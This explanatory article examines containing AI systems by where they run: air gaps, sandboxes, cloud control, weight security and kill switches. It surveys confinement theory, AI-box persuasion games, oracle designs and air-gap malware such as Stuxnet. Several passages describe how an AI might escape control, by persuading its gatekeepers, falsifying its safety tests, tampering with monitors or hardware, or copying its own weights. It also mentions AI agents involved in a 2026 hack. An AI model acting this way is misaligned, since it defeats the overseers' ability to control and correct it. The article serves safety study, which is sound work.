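# Air-gapped computing and cloud deployment as ways to contain AI systems

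## What it means to contain an AI system by choosing where it runs

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach and affect, even if it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Some limits come from training, which can teach a model to refuse certain requests. Others come from the system's surroundings: the building that houses the computers, the cables that run into it, the software between the model and everything else, and the people with authority to turn the machines off. Choosing where a system runs determines much of what surrounds it. An organisation can run a model on machines that have no outside connection and that someone on site can turn off. Or it can use a model over the internet, in a provider's data centre, and rely on the provider to watch the system and withdraw access when something goes wrong. People call both arrangements containment, though they protect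 against rather different things.

### Weights, hardware and agents

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict text well. The weights contain much of what the model has learned. They are stored as files, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer finding out.

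The hardware needed to run a large model is a lot for a household but not much for a company. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights and run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) dates the release to 5 November 2026, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) ranks it as the largest open model in the world. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. According to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, the files take up 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. They fit on a portable disk.

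Running Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model, takes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Spheron ran it on a single server with eight. For the previous version, Kimi K3, which is the same size, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's or AMD's high-end GPUs as the easiest set-up. Moonshot itself recommended 64 or more for K3, so eight is probably nearer the minimum than what a busy service would want.

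*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which proposes a design for isolating dangerous models, describes how a commercial service usually runs a model. Requests wait in queues, ordinary processors distribute them among GPUs, and several copies of the model may work at once. Switching off the system therefore often means switching off many copies on many machines.

Containment also depends on what the model's output can do. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent is a model inside software that turns its output into actions, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message. Mickens and colleagues use the word "port" for any channel that carries inputs to a model or outputs from it, including networks, storage devices and the moving parts of industrial equipment. Factories already connect AI to such equipment. People's Daily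 Online reports that an AI system at the Chinese display maker BOE spots a microscopic defect on the production line, draws up a repair plan and coordinates with the equipment to carry it out. Containing an agent therefore requires someone to account for every port, while containing a chatbot depends mostly on who reads its text.

### Air gaps, sandboxes and clouds

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and the outside world. The standard definition, from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), requires that the two sides have no physical connection and that any data be transferred between them by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Data can therefore still cross an air gap, but only when a person transfers it.

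Vendors use the term "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists logical and cloud "air gaps" alongside the physical kind. These are better called logical isolation, which means separation that software enforces, with firewalls or virtual machines, on hardware that stays physically connected to other systems. (A firewall filters network traffic. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one real computer can host many of them.) The difference matters for containment because a software flaw can break logical isolation without any change to the physical connections.

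A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program, or an agent's actions, can run without reaching other systems. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, collects several definitions, most of which limit a program to the resources someone has approved for it. One definition applies the word to isolating virtual machines from each other. Sandboxes are used inside air-gapped sites as well as in commercial data centres, so an operator can combine a sandbox with an air gap.

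The cloud is computing that customers rent over a network from a provider that owns and runs the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics, two of which bear directly on containment. First, the provider pools its machines and reassigns them among customers as demand shifts, so a customer generally does not know exactly where its work is running, beyond perhaps the country or the data centre. Second, the provider meters all use, which lets it monitor and control that use.

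Software as a service (SaaS) is cloud computing in which customers use the provider's finished software and manage almost nothing underneath it. An AI model offered through a website or a programming interface is SaaS. A customer can instead rent bare machines and install its own software, including a downloaded model. The customer then controls the model, though the provider can still shut down the machines.

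A private cloud need not be isolated, despite its name. Mell and Grance define it as a cloud for a single organisation's exclusive use, but under their definition an outside company may own it, it may be in someone else's building, and it may be connected to other networks.

### Four jobs under one word

"Containment" covers four separate jobs. Much of the confusion in arguments about it arises when someone shows that an arrangement does one of these jobs and concludes that it does the others too.

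The most familiar meaning of containment is keeping the system from acting outside the place where it runs. This guards against a model that misbehaves, either because of a bug or because it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The extreme case is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. Limits on outside action also hinder a malicious user who wants to turn an agent against third parties. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers might argue that a system is safe, defines isolation as sandboxing that leaves only a small number of well-monitored channels to the world. Some channels remain even under this definition, because a system with none would be useless.

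Protecting the weights from theft is a separate task from containing the model, because the adversary is an outside attacker or an employee working for one. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system exfiltration. One defence is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, which works best when the stolen files are very large. Clymer and colleagues treat secure weights as a precondition for all other control measures, because a thief can run the model without those measures. The two tasks overlap in one case, when a model copies its own weights to a machine elsewhere.

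Containment also requires observing what the system does. A malicious user may do harm through requests and answers alone, without touching the network or the files, so somebody has to look at those exchanges. Observation matters for a misbehaving model too, even a well-isolated one. If a model on a disconnected machine writes subtly faulty code and an engineer carries that code out on a disk, the fault escapes even though the air gap worked as designed.

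Stopping the system is the last resort against all three threats. A kill switch is any mechanism that does this quickly, from cancelling an agent's credentials to cutting the power, but it cannot stop a stolen copy. The design by Mickens and colleagues can either disconnect a system or shut it down. One setting closes every port but leaves the processors running so that operators can examine the model's memory. The design also separates monitoring from stopping. Their system passes observations to a detector, and changes the level of isolation when the detector or the human administrators reach a verdict. It also goes offline without a verdict if the supervising software fails one of its own checks or loses contact with the administrators' console.

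Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes a similar division in its companion report on agents, which lists least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility as separate principles.

Operators have four broad arrangements to choose from. The table gives the intention behind each one, job by job.

| Arrangement | Keep the system from acting outside | Keep thieves from the weights | See what it does | Stop it |
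|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped site | No network path exists; people carry data in and out | A thief needs physical entry or an insider | Staff read logs on site | Staff cut the power on site |
| Private data centre with network access | Firewalls and sandboxes restrict what it can reach | Access controls and egress limits guard the files | The operator monitors its own machines, on site or remotely | The operator ends the program, the connection or the power |
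| Cloud service run by the developer | Sandboxes and permissions restrict each customer's agents | Weights stay on servers the developer controls; customers get only outputs | The developer monitors use across all customers | The developer revokes an account or withdraws the model |
| Open weights on anyone's machine | Each user sets the limits, if any | Not attempted: the weights are public | Each user sees only their own copy | Each user stops their own copy |

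Real deployments can combine open weights with an air gap or cloud hosting. A defence ministry can install an open-weight model on an air-gapped network, which contains the ministry's copy but not the copies that thousands of other people have. A hosting company can offer the same model as a cloud service, monitor its own customers and revoke their access, but it has no control over people who use the model elsewhere.

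### Two positions

One view holds that only physical separation is robust against a capable system, because logical isolation consists of software. All large pieces of software have flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in its own enclosure before the operator does. A better firewall only raises the level of skill required. A missing cable has no code to exploit, and a person can check that it is missing by looking.

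Mickens and colleagues come close to this view. They worry that a model could learn about the software supervising it from traces left in shared hardware, so they put the model and its supervisor on separate processor cores. As a backstop, they want switches that physically disconnect the network cables, but in normal operation their model has supervised network access. They also think a model could influence its hardware by persuading a technician to tamper with the equipment or add to it, so they call for regular inspections. Someone who holds the stricter view would accept the backstop but ask why the model was connected to a network at all. That objection has become stronger since OpenAI's agents were involved in the hacking of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026.

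The opposing view is that central operation by a provider gives better monitoring, faster repair and quick revocation. It is concerned with what users do as much as with what the model does. A provider that serves every customer can notice a pattern of requests that would look harmless at any single site. When it finds a flaw, it can fix its own servers and the fix reaches everyone. An air-gapped site has to wait for someone to bring the update in by hand, and both IBM and TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describe the manual work that physical isolation involves. Until then the site runs the flawed version, perhaps with nobody outside knowing how it behaves. A provider can also revoke a user's or an agent's access to a model, account or machine remotely.

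Central operators have physical switches too. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Proposed laws such as the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep some such ability. Vermeer is less hopeful that anyone would use it, since a shutdown would lose the company money and weaken its competitive position. This weakens the case for central control, because the party best able to see a problem has a financial reason not to act on it. At an air-gapped site, the deployer (the organisation using the model) controls the switch but may know much less about what the model is doing.

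The disagreement is largely about which failure seems more likely. If capable models will eventually break out of logical isolation, good monitoring may only record the escape without preventing it. If logical isolation mostly holds, and misuse and unrepaired faults cause most of the damage, a developer who uses an air gap loses the provider's help in order to guard against rare escapes. A developer could reasonably take the first view of an untested model and the second of one that has been in public use for a year.

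### Whether isolation is still feasible

Both positions assume that somebody knows where the system is running and can reach all of it, but computing is not normally set up that way. Cloud providers spread work over pooled machines and move it as demand changes. A popular model needs many copies, and customers want it available wherever they are. To put such a service behind an air gap, an operator would have to undo the arrangement that made it cheap and easy to use.

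Releasing a model's weights lets it run in even more places, which appeals to a developer short of hardware. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to People's Daily Online, a state outlet, which gives no breakdown. The total doesn't measure how many copies are running or how many machines could run a model the size of K3, but it does show that it makes little sense to speak of a single place where an open model runs. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, finds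 that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

Vermeer thought a local cutoff trivial but told Hall that a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". The most capable American models fall between those extremes. Their developers generally keep the weights on private servers and sell access to the public, so one company still controls each model's weights and could in principle put every copy behind a single air gap. It is uncertain how many sites the company would have to disconnect, what its customers would lose, and for which systems anyone would accept those consequences.

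## Theoretical arguments about confining a program or an AI

Theorists disagree about how well isolation would contain a very capable AI, even with sound equipment and careful staff. They mostly agree that the main obstacle is that people who isolate a system still want to use it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied confinement long before there were AI systems to confine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program may secretly pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of this, whereas a program that doesn't work as advertised at least leaves wrong output as evidence.

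A confined program, in Lampson's sense, cannot transmit information to any program except its caller, the one that started it. This has to hold for every program, including one written to leak information. Lampson accepts that some programs that run well when free will fail under confinement.

The simplest rule that would guarantee confinement is total isolation, under which the program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. Lampson calls this rule "quite impractical". On a shared computer, even an ordinary program depends on the operating system for files, memory and processor time, and the operating system also serves other users. So the customer has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every route through which it might leak information.

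Lampson sorts those routes into three kinds: storage that the confined program can write and another program can read; legitimate channels, which are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services; and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information. He doubts that anyone can rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the known channels, he proposes letting the customer decide what goes into them and having the operating system enforce those decisions. Where that is impractical, he suggests accepting some leakage and limiting the amount, which is also the idea behind egress limits on model weights.

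An air gap is roughly total isolation for a whole room or building, though the machines inside can still call on each other. It removes many of the channels Lampson worried about, because the confined program no longer shares a computer with strangers. It does not restrict what the program tells its caller. Lampson reasonably exempted that channel, because the secret was the caller's own data and revealing it to them did no harm. But an AI's operators read its answers and act on them, so for an AI the exempt channel becomes the one to worry about.

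### The people who read the answers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a sealed simulated world, where people could study it before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. He called the ideal a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. He concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useless unless people can observe it, and observing it lets some information out of the simulation.

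Chalmers also pointed out that people would control whether the AI gets out. They would presumably build some way to give it more access, since many of its benefits depend on that. An AI that understood its observers well enough could then persuade them to let it out, without needing a software flaw. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict the information the AI receives as well, including information about human psychology and hints that its world is a simulation. He still expected a system far beyond human intelligence to escape if it wanted to. He was more hopeful about early, less capable systems, and he thought a simulated world was almost certainly safer than a robot body.

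The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a related argument about speed in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, over some years, think of helpful-sounding advice that led to freedom. The argument depends on the captors following the advice. Requiring a team to study each answer for a month before anyone acts on it would reduce the advantage of speed, though not an advantage in intelligence.

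In a reply on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked why people could not simply unplug the machines. Unplugging is a fair answer to an AI that is visibly misbehaving, but a weaker one in the case Chalmers had in mind, where the observers come to believe that the AI is benign and nobody wants to unplug it. Chalmers also worried that it might be wrong to switch off a simulation whose inhabitants might be conscious, and suggested slowing it down instead.

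*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the narrower case of an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. It reviews various methods of control and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still hard to make safe. An answer could deceive its reader, or be accurate and still lead to events that favour the AI's release. Bostrom later proposed building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch an error made by one oracle but would help less against a fault they all shared, which seems likely if their developers had trained them in similar ways.

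Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, tried to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it by using a role-playing game. One player takes the part of an AI in a sealed computer with a text connection. The other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk for at least two hours, and the AI's player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper has not given in. Under rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none but has to keep talking and cannot consult a committee. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the wrong words does not count. Neither player reveals what they said.

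Yudkowsky played the AI in two games in 2002, for $10 and $20, against people who doubted that even a superhuman AI could persuade them to let it out. Both let him out. He later wrote that he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. He was therefore released in three of five games, but he played the AI every time, the gatekeepers volunteered, and there are no public transcripts. Even if the games had been independent trials with randomly chosen gatekeepers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

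If the players' reports are true, the games provide a counterexample to the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse will always refuse. They are weak evidence of how often a trained guard would fail. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake and no real AI to release had less reason to hold out than a real guard would, but the human playing the AI may have been less persuasive than a real AI. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer to how a laboratory might decide, but left others to run the test.

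### The computability argument

Another line of argument concerns whether any procedure could determine in advance what a program will do, and does not involve persuasion. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues supposed that people had already locked a superintelligent AI in a perfect box, and asked whether experts could reliably verify that it was harmless before letting it out.

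Their proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a program with a particular input will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose a program H could always predict whether another program halts. Then someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts a halt and stopping if H predicts an endless run. Either prediction would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

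Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would do what H cannot:

1. Assume that there is a checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. This routine harms people and takes a finite time.
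4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. Running T is harmless in itself, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer of this theory, is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts.
5. Apply the checker to HaltHarm. Its verdict also settles whether T halts. This would work for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

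Applying this result to AI requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. From this they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

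The proof is sound. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces its core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. CSER's main objection is that engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

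The busy beaver problem, an example that Alfonseca and colleagues use, supports both sides of the argument. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. When the article appeared, even the five-state case was open. The champion dated from 1989, and nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the champion was the winner. So people can settle a particular case of an undecidable problem, but this one took 35 years for machines with only five states. That gives little reason for optimism about proving something about a model with trillions of weights.

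CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. This reply is harder to rely on than it was in 2021, because writing and running new programs is a large part of what people use today's agents for. Operators can still cap each program's time and memory. A time limit ensures that a program halts, but what it might do before then is still a serious concern.

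The definition of a solution is also stricter than safety requires. Harm must never approve a dangerous program and never reject a harmless one, and only meeting both requirements together is impossible. A cautious checker could refuse any program that contains a call to HarmHumans, whether or not the program ever reaches it. This checker finishes quickly, and it never lets harm through if the harmful routine can't be disguised. It also rejects HaltHarm when T runs forever and no harm would occur, but that mistake reduces only its usefulness, not its safety. In general, a checker can have a deadline and refuse whatever it has not shown to be safe by then. Some programming languages already reject certain correct programs in this way, because the software that checks them can't establish that they are correct.

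Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They write that approximate methods would leave, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, though they do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. They also note that train scheduling already relies on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. They think its restrictions would rule it out for a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change, but this is a claim about what such work requires and does not follow from the theorem.

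Even a cautious checker needs a definition of harm. In the proof, harm is a labelled routine that a checker could look for, but nobody knows how to write a complete definition of real harm that a program could apply to an AI's plans. This seems a much bigger obstacle in practice than the halting problem. CSER warns that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences even where no theorem makes them unpredictable.

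The fourth step of the proof matters most for isolation. It assumes that a machine cut off from the world cannot hurt anyone, so perfect isolation is a premise of the argument. The theorem is about deciding which programs to allow to act. It does not show that an AI with no outputs could break out, or that a well-built box must leak. Whether a real machine is as isolated as a Turing machine is an engineering question that computability theory cannot settle.

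Some of the confusion comes from how the result has been worded. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 early version of the same article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues surveyed the main proposals and called "such containment" impossible. The 2021 version says "total containment" and adds the passage on approximate solutions. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, dropped the qualification. Its title is much broader than the theorem, and it quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the authors, as saying that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable", which is true only if the algorithm must be right about everything and may not refuse.

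### Usefulness against isolation

The philosophical and mathematical arguments lead to the same dilemma. An AI in a box with no output can't cause harm through what it communicates, but it is also useless. Any output that makes it useful also gives it a way to affect the world. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the extreme of putting an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and point out that this would give up its benefits.

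How much usefulness an operator should give up depends on the system. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes three levels of containment by how much expense or inconvenience they involve. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines, firewalls and sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest expense or inconvenience, for example by using special hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a system that might be superintelligent, and includes allowing it only a few yes-or-no answers and putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

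Babcock and colleagues doubt that researchers in a competitive field would accept heavy containment, because anyone who did would fall behind. Virtualisation and sandboxing are light enough for researchers to accept, but Babcock and colleagues trust them least against a very capable system. They found that every major product of this kind they examined had critical flaws in the previous two years. They propose combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others, and adding tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect something abnormal.

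Babcock and colleagues list physical isolation as a barrier and think it realistic for laboratory tests, but not sufficient. An air gap does not stop an AI from falsifying the results of its own safety tests, interfering with the software that monitors it, or altering the hardware it runs on. A container therefore also needs internal barriers, and the researchers suggest putting a trusted enforcement program alongside the untrusted AI on every machine in the cluster. Only a few people need direct contact with the AI, so a laboratory can screen and train them, though they would face whatever manipulation the AI was capable of. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary way to study an AI safely until developers can rely on its goals and its willingness to accept correction.

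Theorists have also tried to design outputs that are both useful and safe. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and that release earns it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer, and the paper proposes two ways to prevent this.

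Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random share of questions, an automated system hides the answer, waits for the outcome, and scores the prediction. On all other questions, the operators give the oracle zero reward and shut it down before reading the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers. In symbols, the reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which has its highest expected value when o is the true expected value of F. The oracle's best strategy is to predict F honestly, as if nobody will see the prediction.

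That assumption affects what the answers mean. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6, with a published prediction of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design therefore suits questions where publishing the answer doesn't change the outcome and an automated system can check the answer later. Anyone who asks whether a medical treatment works, for example, has to be prepared to run the trial even when the answer stays hidden.

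The other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case it answers yes or no, which is one bit of information. A page of 500 English words stored as plain text takes up about 24,000 bits. Longer lists are more useful but harder to vet. Splitting a question among several oracles can get around the limit on information. If five bits are safe and the question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits, two oracles could supply five bits each, but two messages that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want operators to check and reward one oracle's answer before starting the next.

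Both designs assume that the oracle maximises exactly the reward its designers specified and has no goals beyond the current question. Training does not guarantee this in a large language model, so the safety argument doesn't carry over directly. The underlying approach depends less on these assumptions. An operator can prefer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and pass on no more of the output than necessary. For example, a simple program can verify the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, and because only one set is correct, the AI has almost no room to add a message of its own. A mathematical proof gives it more room, since most theorems have many proofs. If the operator only needs to know that the theorem is true, a separate program can check the proof and report only that it is valid.

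A valuable answer of that kind could justify extensive isolation, but most commercial work is different. A company that uses an agent to write software or deal with customers needs a constant stream of long outputs. Each could take many acceptable forms, and nobody can check every output completely. Heavy containment would remove most of the value the company was paying for.

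## The record of air gaps in military and industrial networks

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and industrial plants have kept computers disconnected from outside networks for decades, and attackers have spent much of that time trying to reach them. This record reflects the effects of staff, deadlines and determined opponents, which the theory of confinement mostly leaves out. However, it concerns outsiders trying to get in, so only parts of it apply to a capable program that is already inside.

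### Why organisations isolate networks, and what still crosses

Military and intelligence agencies isolate networks mainly to protect secrets. The US military uses SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top-secret material. Nakashima (2011) reports in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* that such networks are typically air-gapped from the internet. They also reach bases around the world, so a single air gap can surround a great many computers and users.

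Plant operators worry more about physical damage. Operational technology (OT) is computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines, and an intruder who reaches it can injure people. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with seven partner agencies, points out that OT often stays in use long after its makers stop issuing security updates. The security of such equipment depends mostly on the defenses around it.

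People still have to move data across the gap to do their jobs. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on thumb drives to download combat imagery and share reports. At plants, contractors bring in laptops to maintain the machines, and suppliers want remote access for support. The NCSC warns that one infected laptop can spread malware through a production network.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a sensor, so nothing can travel back. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains that a diode differs from a firewall because its hardware enforces the direction. A plant can use an outward-facing diode to send readings to outside analysts without letting anyone send commands in. A secret network can use an inward-facing one to collect data without leaking any.

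With a diode, the sender gets no acknowledgement that data has arrived, a problem that OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) discusses. A badly placed diode can also disrupt equipment that expects a reply. Diodes don't check what they carry, so an inward-facing one will pass on a malicious file, and an outward-facing one will pass on whatever an AI writes.

A model that takes questions and returns answers needs traffic in both directions. The NCSC advises against building a two-way link from two opposing diodes with software on the trusted side to process the untrusted content. It recommends a "cross domain solution" instead, a set of controls that includes hardware checks on the structure of incoming data. Those checks are much better suited to a temperature reading in a fixed format than to prose or computer code.

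### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside SIPRNet sending signals to request instructions. The program, Agent.btz, had circulated on the internet for months and had turned up on another NATO government's military computers that June. It spread between computers on thumb drives and had also reached JWICS.

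The officials who spoke to Nakashima thought the infection most likely came from someone in Afghanistan who had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, said that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that some of the officers who cleaned up the infection doubted this. Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one, and they could not tell how long the program had been inside the networks.

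The air gap did not keep Agent.btz out of the classified networks, but it may have stopped the program from sending documents out. To steal documents, the program had to contact an outside computer, and officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that it did. Shachtman notes that the classified networks had only very limited connections to the public internet. But one officer told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the program had taken or whether any had got out.

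The program's requests for instructions also revealed its presence. The NSA team devised a reply that ordered it to shut down, and tested it on a server they had driven to another agency in a truck. They could do this only because somebody was monitoring traffic inside the supposedly secure network.

Cleaning up took nearly 14 months. Technicians had to take computers offline one by one and reformat their disks. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later. *Lynn* (Pellerin, 2010), an official article about the deputy secretary's plans, puts the military's total at 15,000 networks and 7 million devices. Containing an AI by shutting down every machine it might have reached would require a reliable list of those machines beforehand.

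Lynn later said that before the infection, defence officials had not believed anyone could get into their classified networks, according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland-security education. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010, over the objections of officers who depended on them. It also made security training and software updates mandatory, sped up installation of threat-detection software on individual computers, and created Cyber Command to coordinate its defences. Lynn also wanted defenders to look for intruders who were already inside the networks.

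These measures did not stop someone from passing a huge number of documents from a classified network to WikiLeaks. The government charged an Army intelligence analyst who already had access to the network. A laboratory that keeps model weights behind an air gap faces the same threat from its own staff.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) puts the damage at more than 1,000 centrifuges.

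Stuxnet targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Engineers program these from ordinary Windows computers, which, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, often have no connection even to the plant's internal network. Symantec thinks Stuxnet spread through local networks and then crossed to the isolated computers on removable drives. From there, it altered the controllers' code and hid the changes. An earlier version, described in Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, spread partly through engineers' routine work because it travelled inside the project files they use to program the controllers.

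How Stuxnet first got into Natanz is still in dispute. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had infected, and Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reported that the logs showed every infection had started outside the plant, contrary to earlier stories suggesting that Stuxnet had escaped from it. On this account, the attackers infected outside companies, and somebody from one of them probably brought the malware into the plant unknowingly.

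Journalists have since reported a more deliberate route. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, wrote that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence brought Stuxnet in on a USB drive. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named a Dutch engineer instead, and one of its sources said the malware was on a water pump he installed. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump…*. The logs and these reports could both be accurate, because the infections Symantec traced began in June 2009, whereas the Dutch reports concern an operation that was already doing damage in 2007.

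The security firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet in June 2010, a year after the date of the earliest sample Symantec had seen. If the damage did begin in 2007, the operation went unnoticed for about three years.

The air gap made the attack expensive. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they needed a replica of the plant's equipment to practise on. One of De Volkskrant's sources said that Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, had put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, though two security researchers have questioned that figure.

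Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending orders to a computer with no outside connection, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program. This makes Stuxnet a rare example of a program that acted alone behind an air gap. But its makers had planned each step for one kind of equipment, whereas a capable AI might work out its own plan after it arrived.

By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Microsoft patched two of the flaws Stuxnet used, and Iran seems to have blocked infected machines from contacting the attackers' servers. Symantec expected worms of this kind to keep spreading among unpatched computers, which tend to include isolated ones.

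### Seventeen cases and a blind spot

The security company ESET (2021) published the broadest review of such attacks, comparing all publicly known malware built for air-gapped networks. Its researchers combined reports from more than ten organisations with some analysis of their own. They included a piece of malware or a set of components only if it had a covert, offline way to pass information between an isolated system and the attacker. They found 17 cases, including Agent.btz. Four of the 17 had come to light in the first half of 2020. The count leaves out anything researchers have found since 2021, and it has no obvious successor.

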